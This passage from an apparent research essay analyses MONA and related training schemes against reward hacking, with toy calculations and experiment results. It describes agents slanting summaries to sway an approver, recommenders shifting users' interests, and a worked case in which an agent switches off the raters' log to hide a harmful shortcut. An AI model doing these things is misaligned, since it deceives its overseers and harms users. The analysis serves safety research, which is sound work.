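Cooperating reduces the immediate reward by 0.5 and adds 1 to the next reward. An agent that values only the present step should always defect, so frequent cooperation shows that the agent has learned to pursue the longer-term gain. Cooperation is harmless here, but in a recommender, giving up immediate reward for a larger later one could mean changing users' interests.

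REINFORCE with γ = 0 almost always learned to defect. The result often changed with the addition of *population-based training*, an outer loop that trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. An agent that has been cooperating is better off when the agents are compared, so the outer loop tends to copy it. This selection passed credit across steps even though no single update did.

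Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, sometimes failed even without an outer loop. In three of five runs with γ = 0, the agent cooperated 80–90% of the time. Cooperation earns about 0 while the agent mostly cooperates, and defection earns about −0.5 while it mostly defects. The estimates mix experience from both periods, so cooperation can look as good as defection even though it always earns less at the current step.

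In a simulated news recommender, population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed users' interests more. Krueger and colleagues tried moving each learner between copies of its environment, so that a different learner would benefit from its earlier actions. This largely worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

A chatbot developer could create a similar outer loop by accident. Suppose the developer trains 20 versions with single-step credit and keeps the one whose users return most often over the next month. If one version happens to make users dependent on it, the developer may select it because those users return more often.

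### What the approver may look at

MONA can lose its protection if the overseer judges an action by its results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make a decision from each summary, and used the reward for that decision as the summary's approval score. Training still credited only one step, but the model again learned to slant its summaries, this time to influence the frozen copy.

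The researchers rank ways of giving approval from safest to least safe. In the safest, the overseer judges whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task. In the next, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues. Approval becomes riskier if the overseer relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, which might predict a high reward without revealing that it comes from a trick. Basing approval on simulated outcomes is riskier still, and basing it on the real outcome recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

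This ranking conflicts with two remedies described earlier, CollabLLM and RLHS. Both judge an answer by its simulated consequences, which MONA excludes. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight can reduce flattery, but for very capable systems they consider it safer to use approval without hindsight and improve the oversight of single steps.

The two sides' experiments are compatible because they used different outcome measures. Looking ahead helped in the RLHS simulation, which measured whether a purchase met the customer's need at a good price. That is close to what the designer wanted. Looking ahead brought back the hack in the loan simulation, where the measure was wrong because it tracked agreement with biased decisions. The developer of a real assistant may not know whether the outcome measure is right.

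*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested approval from an imperfect learned overseer. Two classifiers predicted whether a move belonged to intended behaviour or to hacking, and the difference between their scores served as approval. The agent in the best run never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. The run also had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most configurations were run only once. Heath also confirmed the original contrast of 91.5% and 0%, but from the released results, not a new full training run.

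### What single-step credit gives up

MONA doesn't address harm within a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises the listed tests and returns their expected answers. Single-step credit would reward this, as it rewarded flattery in the one-turn conversations of Williams and colleagues. An agent also still has an incentive to mislead the approver about its current action. *MONA* recommends making each step no larger than an overseer can judge reliably, which is harder when an agent can delete a database with a single command.

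A short-sighted overseer can also make the agent's behaviour worse. Suppose an assistant gets a reward of 0.5 for guessing what a user wants. Asking a question gets no immediate reward but improves the next answer by 0.8. If the overseer foresees the full benefit, it rates the question at 0.8 and the assistant asks. If it expects a benefit of only 0.2, the assistant guesses. Similarly, an overseer that doesn't foresee that a role-play will lead to harm may approve of the assistant agreeing to it.

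In theory, good approval can replace multi-step credit assignment. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the value that an expert's policy would achieve from the next state, the trained policy earns at least as much as the expert, and is optimal if the expert is perfect. But somebody has to provide those values, and for a task with 100 steps that may be almost as hard as solving the task.

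Without good approval, the agent may not learn the task at all. In Camera Dropbox, removing approval or making it noisier meant that the agent needed credit over more steps to succeed, and longer credit horizons also made hacking more common. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent did the task properly over a wider range of horizons. A designer who doesn't know how many steps a hack needs can't identify that range in advance.

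The researchers advised better monitoring instead of MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they expected developers to be able to detect and fix most reward hacking before it did serious damage. They expected the trade-off to change as systems became more capable.

### Short-sighted reward, far-sighted cost

A designer could try to combine the advantages by crediting reward one step at a time and cost over the whole episode. The training signal would be

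$$\big(r_t + r^A_t - b_t\big) - \lambda \hat A^c_t$$

where $b_t$ is a baseline and the cost advantage $\hat A^c_t$ includes harm later in the episode. The studies above don't test this design, so what follows is analysis. Three made-up situations show how it would behave, each with two steps, no approval score and a limit of 0.2 on recorded cost.

In the earlier two-step problem, the mixed design penalizes the riskier choice, B, for the later harm, so it reaches the same solution as full multi-step credit assignment.

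In one set-up, an honest answer gets a reward of 0.5. A manipulative answer gets 0.4 and raises the reward at the next step by 1, but it also does harm that the labels don't capture. Full multi-step credit counts both rewards, so it favours the manipulative answer by 1.4 to 0.5. The mixed design ignores the later reward, so it favours the honest answer by 0.5 to 0.4.

At the first step, an agent can switch off the log that raters read, giving up a reward of 0.05. At the second step, it can take a harmful shortcut for a reward of 1 or work properly for a reward of 0.5. The shortcut has a cost of 1, but only if the log is on.

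With single-step credit for both reward and cost, the agent never switches off the log. At λ = 0.5, it takes the shortcut 20% of the time and meets the limit. With far-sighted cost, switching off the log at that λ and shortcut rate avoids an expected penalty of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which is more than the 0.05 the agent gives up by doing so. As the agent switches off the log more often, recorded cost falls and so does λ, until the shortcut is worth taking even with the log on. At the solution, λ is 0.05, the log is off in 80% of episodes and the agent always takes the shortcut. Recorded cost is exactly 0.2, although actual harm is 1.

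| Actual harm per episode | Single-step reward and cost | Single-step reward, multi-step cost | Multi-step reward and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed harm | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Profitable set-up | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden evidence | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

The mixed design fails in the last situation because it removes only the incentive to set up later rewards. The incentive proof in *MONA* uses the general rule that an agent has an incentive to control anything on a causal path from its action to something in its training score. Recorded costs from later steps are still in the score, so the agent can gain by influencing whatever produces them, including the log, the monitor and the rater.

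A direct cost for tampering would fix the problem in this example. If switching off the log has a cost of 1, the agent can't lower its total cost by doing so. This requires either raters who recognise tampering at the step where it happens or a record that the agent can't alter. A direct cost wouldn't help with subtler steps, such as steering a user away from questions that would reveal the harm.

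The mixed design can also make an agent too cautious. Suppose an early search leads to a later reward of 3 and a later expected cost of 0.5, and λ is 2. The search is worth 3 − 1 = 2 overall, but the mixed design counts only the penalty and values the search at −1. Approval could correct this if the overseer foresees the benefit. Otherwise, the agent learns to avoid useful first steps because they carry some risk.

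Reward and cost also need separate advantage estimates, because the discount factor is 0 for reward and 1 for cost. This would be easy to implement, since Safe RLHF already estimates them separately. However, the usual guarantees for Lagrangian training depend on having a single long-term objective, so they would not apply directly.

The Camera Dropbox code is public, so an initial test would take little work. A researcher could count the second box as a cost that only the camera records, use single-step credit for reward and multi-step credit for cost, and see whether the agent still learns to block the camera.
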